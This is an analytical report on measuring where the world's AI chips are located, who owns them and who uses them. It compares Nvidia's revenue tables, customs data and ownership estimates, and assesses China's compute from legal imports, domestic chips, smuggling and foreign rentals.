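| Taiwan's exports, by destination | Mexico |
| US imports | United States |
| US exports, by destination | Sweden |
| Ownership data | United States |
| Site records | Sweden, if researchers have found the site |
| Data on use, if anyone had them | France |

Few racks would go through all of these steps, but even one shipped straight from Mexico to Texas would appear under Taiwan in Nvidia's revenue and under Mexico in Taiwan's exports.

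### Nvidia's revenue by country

Nvidia's fiscal year 2026 ended on 25 January 2026, so it nearly matches calendar 2025. *Segment Information*, a note to Nvidia's accounts, divides that year's revenue of $215.9 billion into $149.6 billion (69%) from the United States, $42.3 billion (20%) from Taiwan, $19.7 billion (9%) from China and $4.3 billion (2%) from everywhere else. The note assigns revenue to the country where Nvidia's direct customer has its headquarters, so if a German bank buys servers from Dell, the chips count as American. Nvidia warns in the note that the end customer and the shipping destination may be elsewhere, and it does not publish a table of destinations.

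Older versions of the table are even less useful for locating chips. Until the third quarter of fiscal 2026, Nvidia assigned revenue to countries by the customer's billing address. It then switched to the location of the customer's headquarters and recalculated earlier years, so there are two sets of figures for fiscal 2025. Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region* preserves the old ones.

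| Fiscal 2025 revenue | By billing address | By customer headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion | not listed |
| Other | $7.9 billion | $4.4 billion |

By billing address, Singapore was Nvidia's second-largest market, with 18% of revenue. Nvidia explained in its annual report for that year that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices, and that shipments to Singapore were less than 2% of revenue. Some commentators took the 18% as a sign that huge numbers of chips were entering Singapore, or passing through it to China. In the new version, which assigns revenue by customers' headquarters, Singapore can account for at most the $4.4 billion under "other", so companies based elsewhere were responsible for at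 least four-fifths of the Singapore bills. Reassigning the same sales added $16.2 billion to the American figure and $7.9 billion to the Chinese one.

The current basis has a similar problem with Taiwan, because Taiwanese server makers buy chips for customers around the world. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in fiscal 2026 was for end customers in the United States and Europe. If nearly all of the $42.3 billion was data-centre revenue, that share comes to about $32 billion. Assigning all of it to the United States would raise the American share from 69% to 84%, but some of it was for Europe, and Nvidia does not say how much. It also gives no similar estimate for American server makers, whose foreign sales inflate the American figure.

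The Taiwanese share can also change suddenly. Nvidia's filing for the quarter to 26 July 2026 (Nvidia, 2026) gives figures for the quarter and the half-year, and subtracting the first from the second gives the figures for the previous quarter.

| Customer headquarters | February to April 2026 | May to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $63.8 billion (78%) | $60.1 billion (62%) |
| Taiwan | $12.0 billion (15%) | $27.0 billion (28%) |
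| China, including Hong Kong | $4.6 billion (6%) | $7.9 billion (8%) |
| Other | $1.3 billion (2%) | $1.3 billion (1%) |

The American share in these figures fell by 16 percentage points in three months, probably because large American buyers ordered more of their hardware through Taiwanese server makers, not because a smaller share of new chips went to the United States. Nvidia's revenue from hyperscalers, which probably includes such indirect purchases, rose from $43.1 billion to $48.7 billion over the same period. Three direct customers each provided 13–16% of revenue over the half-year, but only one was large enough for Nvidia to report in the second quarter.

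### What customs records can show

Customs records are a useful check on site databases because they do not depend on anyone finding a data centre, but their categories mix AI hardware with other goods. Tom's Hardware's *US imports from Taiwan now exceed imports from China* reports that Taiwan exported $238.6 billion of goods under chapter 84 of the international customs code in 2025, 94% more than in 2024. The United States took $145.8 billion of this, or 61%. Chapter 84 also includes personal computers and nuclear reactors, so 61% is at best a rough guide to the American share of Taiwan's AI servers.

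De Soyres and colleagues at the Federal Reserve used three narrower codes: 8471.50, which includes complete servers; 8471.80, which includes the boards that hold GPUs; and 8473.30, for parts such as graphics cards. The United States also has a code for GPUs alone, but recorded imports under it are far too small to match TSMC's output, probably because most GPUs cross the border inside larger products. The three codes still include ordinary servers and computer parts.

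Countries also classify the same goods differently. In July 2025 the United States and Taiwan each recorded about $13 billion of trade with the other in the three codes combined. The United States put most of it under 8471.50, while Taiwan put more under the other two. Adding the codes together largely removes this discrepancy but mixes parts with finished machines.

The data can still show large movements. De Soyres and colleagues found that China's imports under these codes fell in the second quarter of 2025, and that the European Union's had grown only slightly over several years. Some European servers may have entered under other codes, but a build-up as large as America's would have been hard to miss. This is evidence that Europe's share of new AI hardware was small up to the middle of 2025, and it doesn't depend on any list of sites.

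American imports surged in the first quarter of 2025, partly because companies hurried to bring goods in before new tariffs. Hardware that arrived early may have sat in a warehouse, so a surge in imports need not mean a surge in operating capacity.

### Assembly in Mexico and Vietnam

Many servers for American data centres come from Mexico, where Taiwanese companies have built large factories. Mexico exported over $70 billion of data-centre equipment to the United States in 2025, according to Kelly's article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, *Taiwan firms key to nearshoring and reshoring to support AI boom*. That is almost half the value of everything Taiwan sent to the United States under chapter 84. Estimates of American purchases based only on Taiwan's direct exports therefore miss a large part of them.

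Kelly's other figures show how quickly the route has grown. Mexico's exports under all of heading 8471, which includes laptops, more than doubled in a year to over $85 billion. Exports of server boards and other parts under heading 8473 rose from about $2 billion in 2023 to $9.2 billion in 2025. Foxconn also planned to open the world's largest Nvidia GB200 assembly site in Guadalajara in early 2026.

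De Soyres and colleagues found that Mexico's exports of AI-related goods went overwhelmingly to the United States, while Vietnam's were growing both to the United States and to other markets. An analyst can therefore reasonably assume that a server exported from Mexico will run in the United States, but has to look up the destination of one exported from Vietnam.

Assembly in several countries also causes double counting. If Foxconn sends boards worth $2.5 million from Taiwan to Mexico, and then a finished rack worth $3.2 million from Mexico to the United States, world trade statistics include $5.7 million for a rack worth $3.2 million. Sending the rack on to Sweden adds another $3.2 million. De Soyres and colleagues put world trade in their three codes at over $272 billion in the first half of 2025, and some of the hardware in that total must appear more than once. To estimate how many chips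 stay in a country, an analyst needs to subtract those that leave:

chips that stay = chips made there + chips imported, alone or inside machines − chips exported, alone or inside machines

American import data count a rack from Mexico only once, unless its parts had already passed through the United States. However, the data also include some chips that are later re-exported. Nvidia disclosed that H200s licensed for sale to China must first be inspected in the United States, so they count as American imports even though their buyers are Chinese.

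Customs agencies record values more reliably than numbers of chips, and converting values to numbers depends on prices. At the average prices in Epoch AI's model, an H100 costs $25,600 and a Blackwell chip $37,200, but the Blackwell has 2.53 times the computing power. Spending $10 billion therefore buys 390,000 H100e of computing power in H100s or 680,000 H100e in Blackwells. If a country's imports doubled in value while it switched completely from H100s to Blackwells, the computing power it imported would rise about 3.5-fold. An increase in the price of memory, by contrast, would raise the value of imports without adding any computing power.

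Four Taiwanese companies, Foxconn, Inventec, Wistron and Pegatron, announced plans in 2025 to build AI servers in Texas. Once these plants open, the United States will import more boards and fewer complete servers. A board is worth less than the server that contains it, so import values could fall even if the number of chips stayed the same.

### From Nvidia's customers to the owners of its chips

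The ownership route avoids customs codes by starting with the companies that buy most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers own about 60% of all Nvidia computing power and that xAI owns at least 3%. CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner. Roughly a quarter belongs to companies for which Epoch AI has no comprehensive breakdown, and Chinese companies own the small remainder.

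To divide Nvidia's sales among the hyperscalers, Epoch AI combines Nvidia's remarks about its largest customers with analysts' estimates, and checks the results against each company's capital spending. For 2025 it attributes 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7–8% to Oracle. It then converts shares of revenue into shares of chips. Hyperscalers pay an estimated 5–10% less than other buyers, so they get more chips for their money:

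chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

Here *h* is the hyperscalers' share of the market and *d* is their discount. With *h* at 50%, the adjustment is 3–6%, so an error in the discount matters little.

The definition of a hyperscaler matters more. Nvidia began publishing quarterly hyperscale revenue in 2026. The first version of its table adds up to $105.6 billion for fiscal 2026, or 55% of data-centre revenue. One quarter later, Nvidia moved one unnamed company into the category because that company's business model had changed. The revised table gives $123.8 billion, or 64%, for the same year. Epoch AI's 60% falls between the two, although it measures computing power accumulated over several years instead of one year's revenue. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, the hyperscale share was 56%, or $60.1 billion out of $107.6 billion, according to secwatch.observer's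 *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

Hyperscalers have a larger share of all AI computing than of Nvidia computing, because Google and Amazon also have their own chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts their share of all AI computing at over 70% at the end of 2025. Google alone had about five million H100e, a quarter of the world total, with almost four million of that in TPUs.

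### From owners to locations

American companies can install their chips abroad, so ownership alone does not show which country a chip runs in. Site records show that some purchases stayed in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e of Nvidia chips in the first three quarters of 2025, and that about 250,000 H100e were in place at Abilene, Texas, by September. That places about half of Oracle's purchases in Texas, but the rest could be in any country where Oracle has data centres.

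Amazon, Microsoft and Google each run groups of data centres, called cloud "regions", on six continents. Customers want servers nearby because distance causes delays, and some have to keep their data in their own country. Many of these regions offer AI chips, but none of the companies publishes how many it has in each country.

The effect on the American share can be large. The five hyperscalers, xAI and CoreWeave together own about 77% of the world's AI computing power. Chinese companies own about 6%, and other owners have the remaining 17%. The table below shows how the share located in the United States varies with the fraction of the seven American companies' chips that are abroad and the fraction of the other owners' chips that are in the United States. It assumes that Chinese companies have no chips in the United States.

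| American companies' chips abroad | US share if a quarter of other owners' chips are there | US share if half are there |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 78% |
| 20% | 66% | 70% |
| 30% | 58% | 62% |

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that the United States hosts 75% of the world total. For that to be true, these companies would have to keep only about 8–14% of their computing power abroad. That is possible, since their largest known AI campuses are in the United States, but the ownership data are not enough to confirm it.

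The other owners are probably much less American. Many are neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Others are part of what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects to build up the computing capacity of countries other than the United States. Companies usually own these projects, with government backing. Sovereign AI made up 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, and Nvidia said it came mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Epoch AI thinks these projects overlap little with hyperscalers' foreign data centres.

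About two-thirds of the Nvidia computing power sold by the end of 2025 was sold that year. If sovereign AI buyers got computing power in proportion to their spending, their 2025 purchases come to about 10% of the Nvidia total, or 40% of the part that Epoch AI does not break down. Adding earlier purchases and other foreign companies would raise the foreign share, so the table puts at most half of the chips in that part in the United States.

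Sovereign AI is further evidence that Nvidia's geographic table is a poor guide to where chips run. Sovereign AI's fifteen per cent share of fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue is about $29 billion, but the table lists only $4.3 billion from all customers headquartered outside the United States, Taiwan and China. So at least $25 billion of hardware for foreign projects appears to be recorded under those three places, presumably because the projects bought it through server makers.

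### The same 100,000 chips counted three ways

Suppose Nvidia sells 100,000 B200s in GB200 servers, in four batches:

| Chips | Direct customer | Final owner | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Taiwanese server maker | American hyperscaler | United States |
| 25,000 | American hyperscaler | American hyperscaler | United States |
| 20,000 | American hyperscaler | American hyperscaler | Europe |
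| 15,000 | American server maker | French cloud company | Europe |
| **American share** | **60%** | **85%** | **65%** |

Of these chips, 65% are in the United States. Nvidia's revenue table would put the share at 60%, and ownership data would put it at 85%. The revenue figure is closer only because its two errors nearly cancel. It leaves out 40,000 chips that are in the United States and includes 35,000 that are in Europe. If the hyperscaler had bought the first batch directly, the revenue share would have been 100%, even though the location of each chip would have been the same.

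Counting chips by location rather than by owner more than doubles Europe's estimated power requirement. The 35,000 chips in Europe need about 94 MW of facility power, at 2,090 W of IT power per chip and peak overheads of 1.2 for the hyperscaler and 1.4 for the French company. Counting only the European-owned chips would give 44 MW.

### Choosing a method for the question

Site records are the best starting point for power planning because they give the location, size and opening date of each load. Trade data can show whether a country is importing much more hardware than its known sites could hold, but not which part of the grid will have to power it. Ownership data are a poor substitute, especially for countries where American cloud companies own most of the chips.

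Control of chips depends on both ownership and location. The American government can give orders to an American company about its chips abroad, while the host government has authority over the building and its power supply. A useful count would therefore list American-owned chips in other countries, such as the 20,000 in the third batch, separately instead of assigning them to either country alone. Nvidia's revenue table can't be used for such a count because it identifies neither the final owner nor the site.

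Ownership data doesn't show who uses the chips. OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its from Google and Amazon, so counting only the chips they own would credit two of the leading AI developers with almost no computing power. Anthropic has started to buy some chips of its own, with $21 billion of TPU orders in late 2025 and early 2026. Similarly, a national total for China based on ownership would leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

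Contracts would be the best evidence of use, but most are private. Nvidia's filing of August 2026 describes an exception. That month, Nvidia guaranteed part of the lease and power payments for a planned site in Pike County, Ohio. The filing gives the site's location, its planned IT power of about 4.25 GW and its tenant, an affiliate of OpenAI, though the first phase is not due until Nvidia's fiscal 2029. Shorter rentals are much harder to track, since a cloud company can transfer chips from one customer to another without moving them or reporting the change.

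## How many AI chips China has

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies had the use of about 2.8 million H100e of AI computing power, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, published the estimate in 2026. It is the sum of four sources of supply:

| Source | Central estimate | Interval |
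|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 H100e | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 H100e | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips smuggled into China | 452,000 H100e | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1.03 million H100e | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million H100e | 1.8–4.8 million |

The interval for the total is probably too wide. Its lower end is the sum of the four estimates' lower ends, and its upper end is the sum of their upper ends, which would be right only if all four estimates were too low or too high together. If their errors were independent, the interval would be about 2.2 to 4.0 million.

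Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's total is 1.82 million H100e, or 9% of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide by then. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggled chips at 660,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's chip accounts give Chinese companies another 1.16 million, which adds up to the same total. But ChinaTalk took its counts of Nvidia's and Huawei's chips largely from Epoch AI, so the two totals share much of their data. Their differences happen to cancel, because Epoch AI counts about 200,000 H100e more in smuggled chips and ChinaTalk counts about 200,000 more in legal imports and Chinese designs.

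### Omitted chips and misassigned chips

If an analyst misses a chip in China, the effect on the world total depends on who made it. Nvidia's revenue includes every smuggled H100, because Nvidia sold the chip to someone. An analyst who overlooks the smuggling therefore gets the world total right but assigns the chip to the wrong country. Huawei's chips do not appear in Nvidia's revenue or TSMC's packaging output, so an analyst who relies on those records leaves them out of both China's total and the world's.

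The table shows what happens to each count if an analyst overlooks one source.

| Source overlooked | World total | Located in China | Owned by Chinese companies | Used by Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | Unchanged | Too low | Too low | Too low |
| Chips made in China | Too low | Too low | Too low | Too low |
| Smuggled chips | Unchanged | Too low | Too low | Too low |
| Chips rented abroad | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Too low |

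Smuggling has the larger effect on national shares. Counting 660,000 smuggled H100e in China raises its share of the world total from about 6% to 9%. Epoch AI assumes that none of these chips came from sales it credits to hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI, since most seem to have passed through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies. On that assumption, the chips would be part of the residual in Epoch AI's ownership data for Nvidia, which is about 3.3 million H100e. They would make up a fifth of the residual at Epoch AI's central estimate and about half at the upper end of its interval, so an analyst who divides the residual among Southeast Asian countries could greatly overestimate their computing capacity.

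Omitting Chinese-made chips distorts estimates for China more than estimates for the world. A total built only from TSMC's packaging output would miss about 900,000 H100e, less than 5% of the world's computing power but half of that in mainland China. Epoch AI's world total includes Huawei and Cambricon chips, so it misses only about 160,000 H100e from Alibaba, Baidu, Hygon and smaller designers, less than 1% of the world's computing power.

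Two facts complicate the table. TSMC made many of the processor dies in Huawei's chips, so its wafer revenue includes some hardware that its packaging figures leave out. ChinaTalk's figure for rented chips includes clusters that Chinese companies built abroad for themselves. If the companies own the chips in some of these clusters, a count by ownership is also too low.

### Legal imports

Legal imports are the best-documented source because the sellers are public companies. The chips changed each time the United States tightened its export rules:

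| Period | Main Nvidia chips | Number sold to China | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 H100e |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800 | 238,000 | 155,000 H100e |
| 2024 to April 2025 | H20 | 1.5 million | 224,000 H100e |

AMD's chips add about 22,000 H100e. The A100 figure is the least certain, because Nvidia sold the same chip everywhere and analysts have to estimate China's share, which Epoch AI puts at 10–20%. Nvidia made the later chips for the Chinese market, so almost all went to Chinese customers. One exception was about $500 million of H20s that Nvidia sold to a customer elsewhere. Epoch AI's median estimate for all of Nvidia's official sales to China is 400,000 H100e, about 9% below the ChinaTalk figures for the same chips.

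Counting chips in H100e understates how many users China's legal imports can serve, because H100e measures arithmetic speed, not memory speed. The H20 makes up three-quarters of the legally imported chips but less than half of their computing power, because its arithmetic is slow. Its memory is fast, however, and running a model for users often depends more on memory than on arithmetic. ChinaTalk judges the H20 arguably better than the H100 for that work.

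### Huawei's output in 2025

Estimates of how many Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025 differ by a factor of four. The US Commerce Department said 200,000. Bernstein estimated 700,000, split evenly between the older 910B and the newer 910C. Bloomberg reported about 300,000 of the 910C alone. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) gave the highest figure, a forecast of 805,000, including 653,000 of the 910C. Epoch AI settled on about 800,000, mainly because SemiAnalysis had published far more detail than anyone else, so the two estimates are not independent.

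The Commerce Department's number may be low because the department counted only chips from a wholly Chinese supply chain, as Epoch AI suggests, and much of Huawei's output did not qualify. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. The 910B uses one die and the 910C two, so all the chips SemiAnalysis counts for 2024 and 2025 would have needed about two million dies. TSMC's dies could have supplied all of those chips, leaving about a third of the dies to cover losses in packaging, but Huawei also used dies from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker.

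The 910C's memory was foreign too. Epoch AI reports that a disassembled chip contained memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. China had bought about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied seven million of those stacks in December 2024, after the United States had announced controls on HBM but before companies had to comply. Chinese factories were making very little HBM in 2025, so a count of chips with both Chinese dies and Chinese memory would have been well under 200,000.

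Patel and colleagues reject the 200,000 figure even for Chinese dies. They estimate that SMIC could make over a million Ascend dies using less than 10% of its advanced capacity. This is a good argument about dies, but it doesn't settle how many finished chips Huawei shipped, because a die is useless without memory.

The dispute hardly affects the world total. Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 chips equals 530,000 H100e, while 200,000 chips would equal at most about 155,000. The difference is 2% of the world's AI computing power, but a third of the computing power Epoch AI attributes to Chinese companies.

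Converting Ascends to H100e adds some error. Published figures for the 910B's 16-bit rate range from 280 to 400 trillion operations a second. Huawei has not published an 8-bit rate for the 910C, so Epoch AI assumes it is double the 16-bit rate, as it is for the 910B. Of the 530,000 H100e, 460,000 depend on this assumption.

### Cambricon and the smaller designers

Cambricon's accounts allow a much tighter estimate. Its annual report says that it sold 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Some were small, cheap chips for devices outside data centres, which brought in only 3.39 million yuan. Epoch AI estimates their price at 471 yuan each from the previous year's figures, and subtracts them:

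117,436 − (3,390,000 ÷ 471) ≈ 110,000 data-centre chips

The price of the small chips is a guess, but it has little effect on the result, which would rise by less than 7% even if Cambricon had sold none of them. Performance is more uncertain, because there are few public specifications for the Siyuan 590, which makes up nearly all of these sales. At Epoch AI's estimate of 0.26 H100e each, the 2025 sales equal about 29,000 H100e, a small fraction of Huawei's.

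Alibaba's chip division is probably the second-largest Chinese supplier, with 470,000 chips to date, but ChinaTalk rates each at only 0.15 H100 equivalents. The Chinese designers other than Huawei had sold about 1.2 million chips, with the combined computing power of 200,000 H100s.

### Two estimates of smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It made one estimate from chips that went missing outside China and another from sales inside China. Since every smuggled chip has to leave the legal market and reach a buyer, the two should agree.

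The first estimate starts from indictments and news investigations, which describe about 282,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips. Two cases account for almost 90% of this. American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of servers, but explicitly say only that $510 million worth reached China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown where the other 50,000 are. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and allows for the possibility that none of the missing Megaspeed chips went to China.

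It then scales up for smuggling that nobody has detected:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ detection rate

The median result is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. At the median detection rate of 25%, this implies that about 130,000 H100e of the alleged chips really arrived. Keeping that number and changing only the detection rate shows how much depends on it:

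| Detection rate | Smuggled chips |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million H100e |
| 25% | 530,000 H100e |
| 60% | 220,000 H100e |
| 80% | 165,000 H100e |

Epoch AI estimated the 25% detection rate by analogy with tax evasion, where investigators detect about a quarter of cases, and corporate fraud, where they detect about a third. It gives the upper end of its range as 80% in the main text but 60% in a note. The rate for chips could be higher than for tax evasion if the largest operations are the easiest to notice, since a few of them may carry most of the volume.

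The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, and then allows for chips that reach their users without passing through a dealer. For 2024, Epoch AI took a range of 38 to 150 dealers from earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, along with a range of 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer. It assumed that dealers handled about 82% of the trade. Taking the geometric midpoint of each range gives:

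75 dealers × 1,565 chips ÷ 82% ≈ 143,000 chips

Reporters had at least a rough count of the dealers, but sales per dealer are uncertain by a factor of almost 60. The median estimate for 2024 and 2025 combined is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combined the two estimates by repeatedly drawing a random value from each and averaging the pair, with more weight on the first estimate. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the second estimate's 700,000, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values and one very high draw is enough to make a pair's average high.

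Averaging also narrows the interval. The combined lower limit of 290,000 is above the lower limits of both estimates, because both draws in a pair are rarely unusually low. The narrower interval is justified only if the two methods make independent errors. Five cases appear in both sets of evidence, although they amount to only about 9,000 H100e. More seriously, both methods depend heavily on what journalists managed to find. If the errors rose and fell together, the combined interval would be roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million.

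ChinaTalk's lower figure of 452,000 H100e is not strong evidence against this, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on the CNAS work. Epoch AI estimates 23% more smuggled chips than ChinaTalk but 47% more computing power, mostly because it assumes about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. ChinaTalk also treated all 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate for 2024 as H100s. According to Epoch AI, about a third of them were A100s in the CNAS model, and counting them that way would reduce ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000 H100e.

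New evidence can move these estimates a long way. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 H100e before the Supermicro indictment and 312,000 after it.

### Chips rented abroad

Rentals are the largest of ChinaTalk's four sources and the hardest to check. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing serves companies based in China, and none would say. It therefore assigned a range to each known or reported project, added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres, and applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals. The largest item is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle operates for ByteDance. The estimate also includes projects for Tencent and Alibaba elsewhere in Southeast Asia.

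Another analysis from 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to about nine million H100e. The upper limit is the computing power that remains after subtracting what American AI developers rent. It is almost half of the world total and far more than news reports suggest. If those reports are accurate, the analysis favours a number near the lower limit. ChinaTalk's 1.03 million is higher partly because it includes a multiplier for undiscovered rentals, which no direct evidence supports.

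ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use chips abroad for large training runs, because signals are delayed over long distances. This is not very convincing, since most traffic during training is between chips in the same data centre, and the developer mainly needs to send data in and get the finished model out. A reader of the article pointed out that Chinese rules on sending data abroad may be a bigger obstacle. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell hardware, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. An export lawyer it cites thought the models might have been trained in data centres abroad.

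Renting became harder in November, when BIS (2026), the export-control agency of the US Commerce Department, announced a rule against using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions. The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies if the exporter reports the transaction. Those reports could give the US government a much better record of which chips go to Southeast Asia, but the public may not see it.

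Rentals may have grown since 2025, judging by the rule's expected effect on Nvidia's sales. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, Technopolis News reports. At the price of Nvidia's B300, that is roughly two to three million H100e. Some of the lost sales would be to customers in the five countries who have nothing to do with China, so this is a loose upper limit on new Chinese rentals.

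### The estimate from demand

ChinaTalk published a second estimate the next day, by a different analyst who had not seen the first result. *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* estimates China's computing capacity from the work that Chinese AI systems do, and also arrives at 2.8 million H100e.

The analyst estimated that running models for users keeps 237,000 H100e in constant use. Business customers account for about 50,000 of these, assuming they use 40% as much as American ones. Recommendation systems for video and shopping apps account for 30,000. Surveillance, military and industrial systems account for 45,000, though the analyst is least confident in this figure. Casual chatbot users, who number in the hundreds of millions, account for only about 1,000.

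Chips that serve users are idle at quiet times, so the analyst divided by 55%, and then added 128,000 H100e for training:

237,000 ÷ 55% + 128,000 ≈ 558,000 H100e

The analyst based the training figure on the 2.8 million chip-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, and raised that number by half in case DeepSeek had understated it. The analyst then extended the estimate to cover other developers and failed experiments, and assumed that training clusters run for four months a year.

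The last step is to divide the 558,000 by 20%, the assumed share of China's chips in use at any moment, to allow for chips in transit, in reserve or awaiting installation. This gives 2.8 million. A share of 10% would give 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million. The two ChinaTalk analysts worked separately, but the close match depends on a percentage taken from conversations and common opinion. A share of 25%, just as easy to defend, would give 2.2 million.

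The last division also counts some idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that are idle at night and training clusters that are idle between runs. If only 20% of all chips are in use at any moment, the right number to divide is the number in use. That is 237,000 for serving users plus an average of about 34,000 for training:

(237,000 + 34,000) ÷ 20% ≈ 1.36 million H100e

This estimate is half the published figure. Four-fifths of China's computing power is also unlikely to have been idle when buyers were so short of chips. By October 2026, a server with eight H200s sold in mainland China for more than six million yuan, about three times its price a year earlier, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). A higher rate of use would reduce the estimate further.

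It is also unclear which supply figure the demand estimate should match. The workloads include work on rented chips, which suggests using the full 2.8 million, but the 20% describes chips that China has bought, which suggests using the 1.82 million without rentals. The demand estimate gives a lower limit of about half a million H100e and suggests that a total in the low millions is reasonable, but it can't show that 2.8 million is more likely than 1.5 million or 4 million. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later gave the result of the two articles as roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million, a much narrower range than either article supports.

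### Why China is not a smaller United States

Using American ratios to fill gaps in Chinese data gives wrong estimates, starting with the chips themselves. ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and Chinese designs add up to 4.4 million chips with a total of 1.37 million H100e. That is 0.31 H100e per chip, compared with a world average of about one at the end of 2025. An analyst who multiplied China's chip count by the world average would get more than three times the correct computing capacity.

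Comparing raw chip counts has the same effect. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million at the end of 2025, a ratio of three to one, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Measured in H100e, the seven largest American owners had about 15.4 million and Chinese companies 1.16 million, a ratio of thirteen to one. CSIS notes that the gap in computing power is larger, but its headline comparison uses the number of chips.

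Peak arithmetic speed may still overstate how useful the Chinese chips are. Chinese-designed chips supply half of the computing power in mainland China, but the leading developers there still rely mainly on Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Software is one reason. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

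The bottlenecks also differ. TSMC's packaging capacity was a good guide to chip output in early 2025, but the Chinese equivalent, SMIC's output of dies, would have greatly overstated China's chip output. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for one million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, nearly twice as many chips as they expected Huawei to ship, because Huawei did not have enough memory to finish the rest.

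An American company that can pay for Nvidia's chips can usually buy them, so its spending is a good guide to its computing power. Spending is a weaker guide for a Chinese company, which also needs permission from two governments, either of which could stop a sale in 2026.

### H200 sales, Huawei and memory in 2026

American rules have let Nvidia sell the H200 to China under licence since January 2026. The chip has over six times the processing performance of the H20, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, so large sales would have changed China's total quickly. American officials approved ten Chinese buyers, but the Chinese government held back most of the imports. The Information reported in July that China might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in all. In November about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, AsiaOne reports. Several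 large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That revenue equals roughly 94,000 chips at the H200's estimated price of $25,600, so most of the 600,000 must come from earlier sales or still belong to Nvidia or a distributor.

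The number of AI chips China has depends on whether these chips are counted by ownership, location or use. If Chinese companies have paid for them, they add 600,000 H100e to what those companies own, raising the 2025 figure by about half. By location, they count as Chinese only if China includes Hong Kong, as it does in Nvidia's accounts and American export rules. Chinese companies cannot use their computing power until the chips reach a data centre.

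Chinese companies have also turned to weaker hardware that the export rules allow. Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. Epoch AI's sales data cover Nvidia's flagship AI chips but not its lesser cards, so a large delivery could be missing from both the Chinese and world totals, even though an American company designed the hardware.

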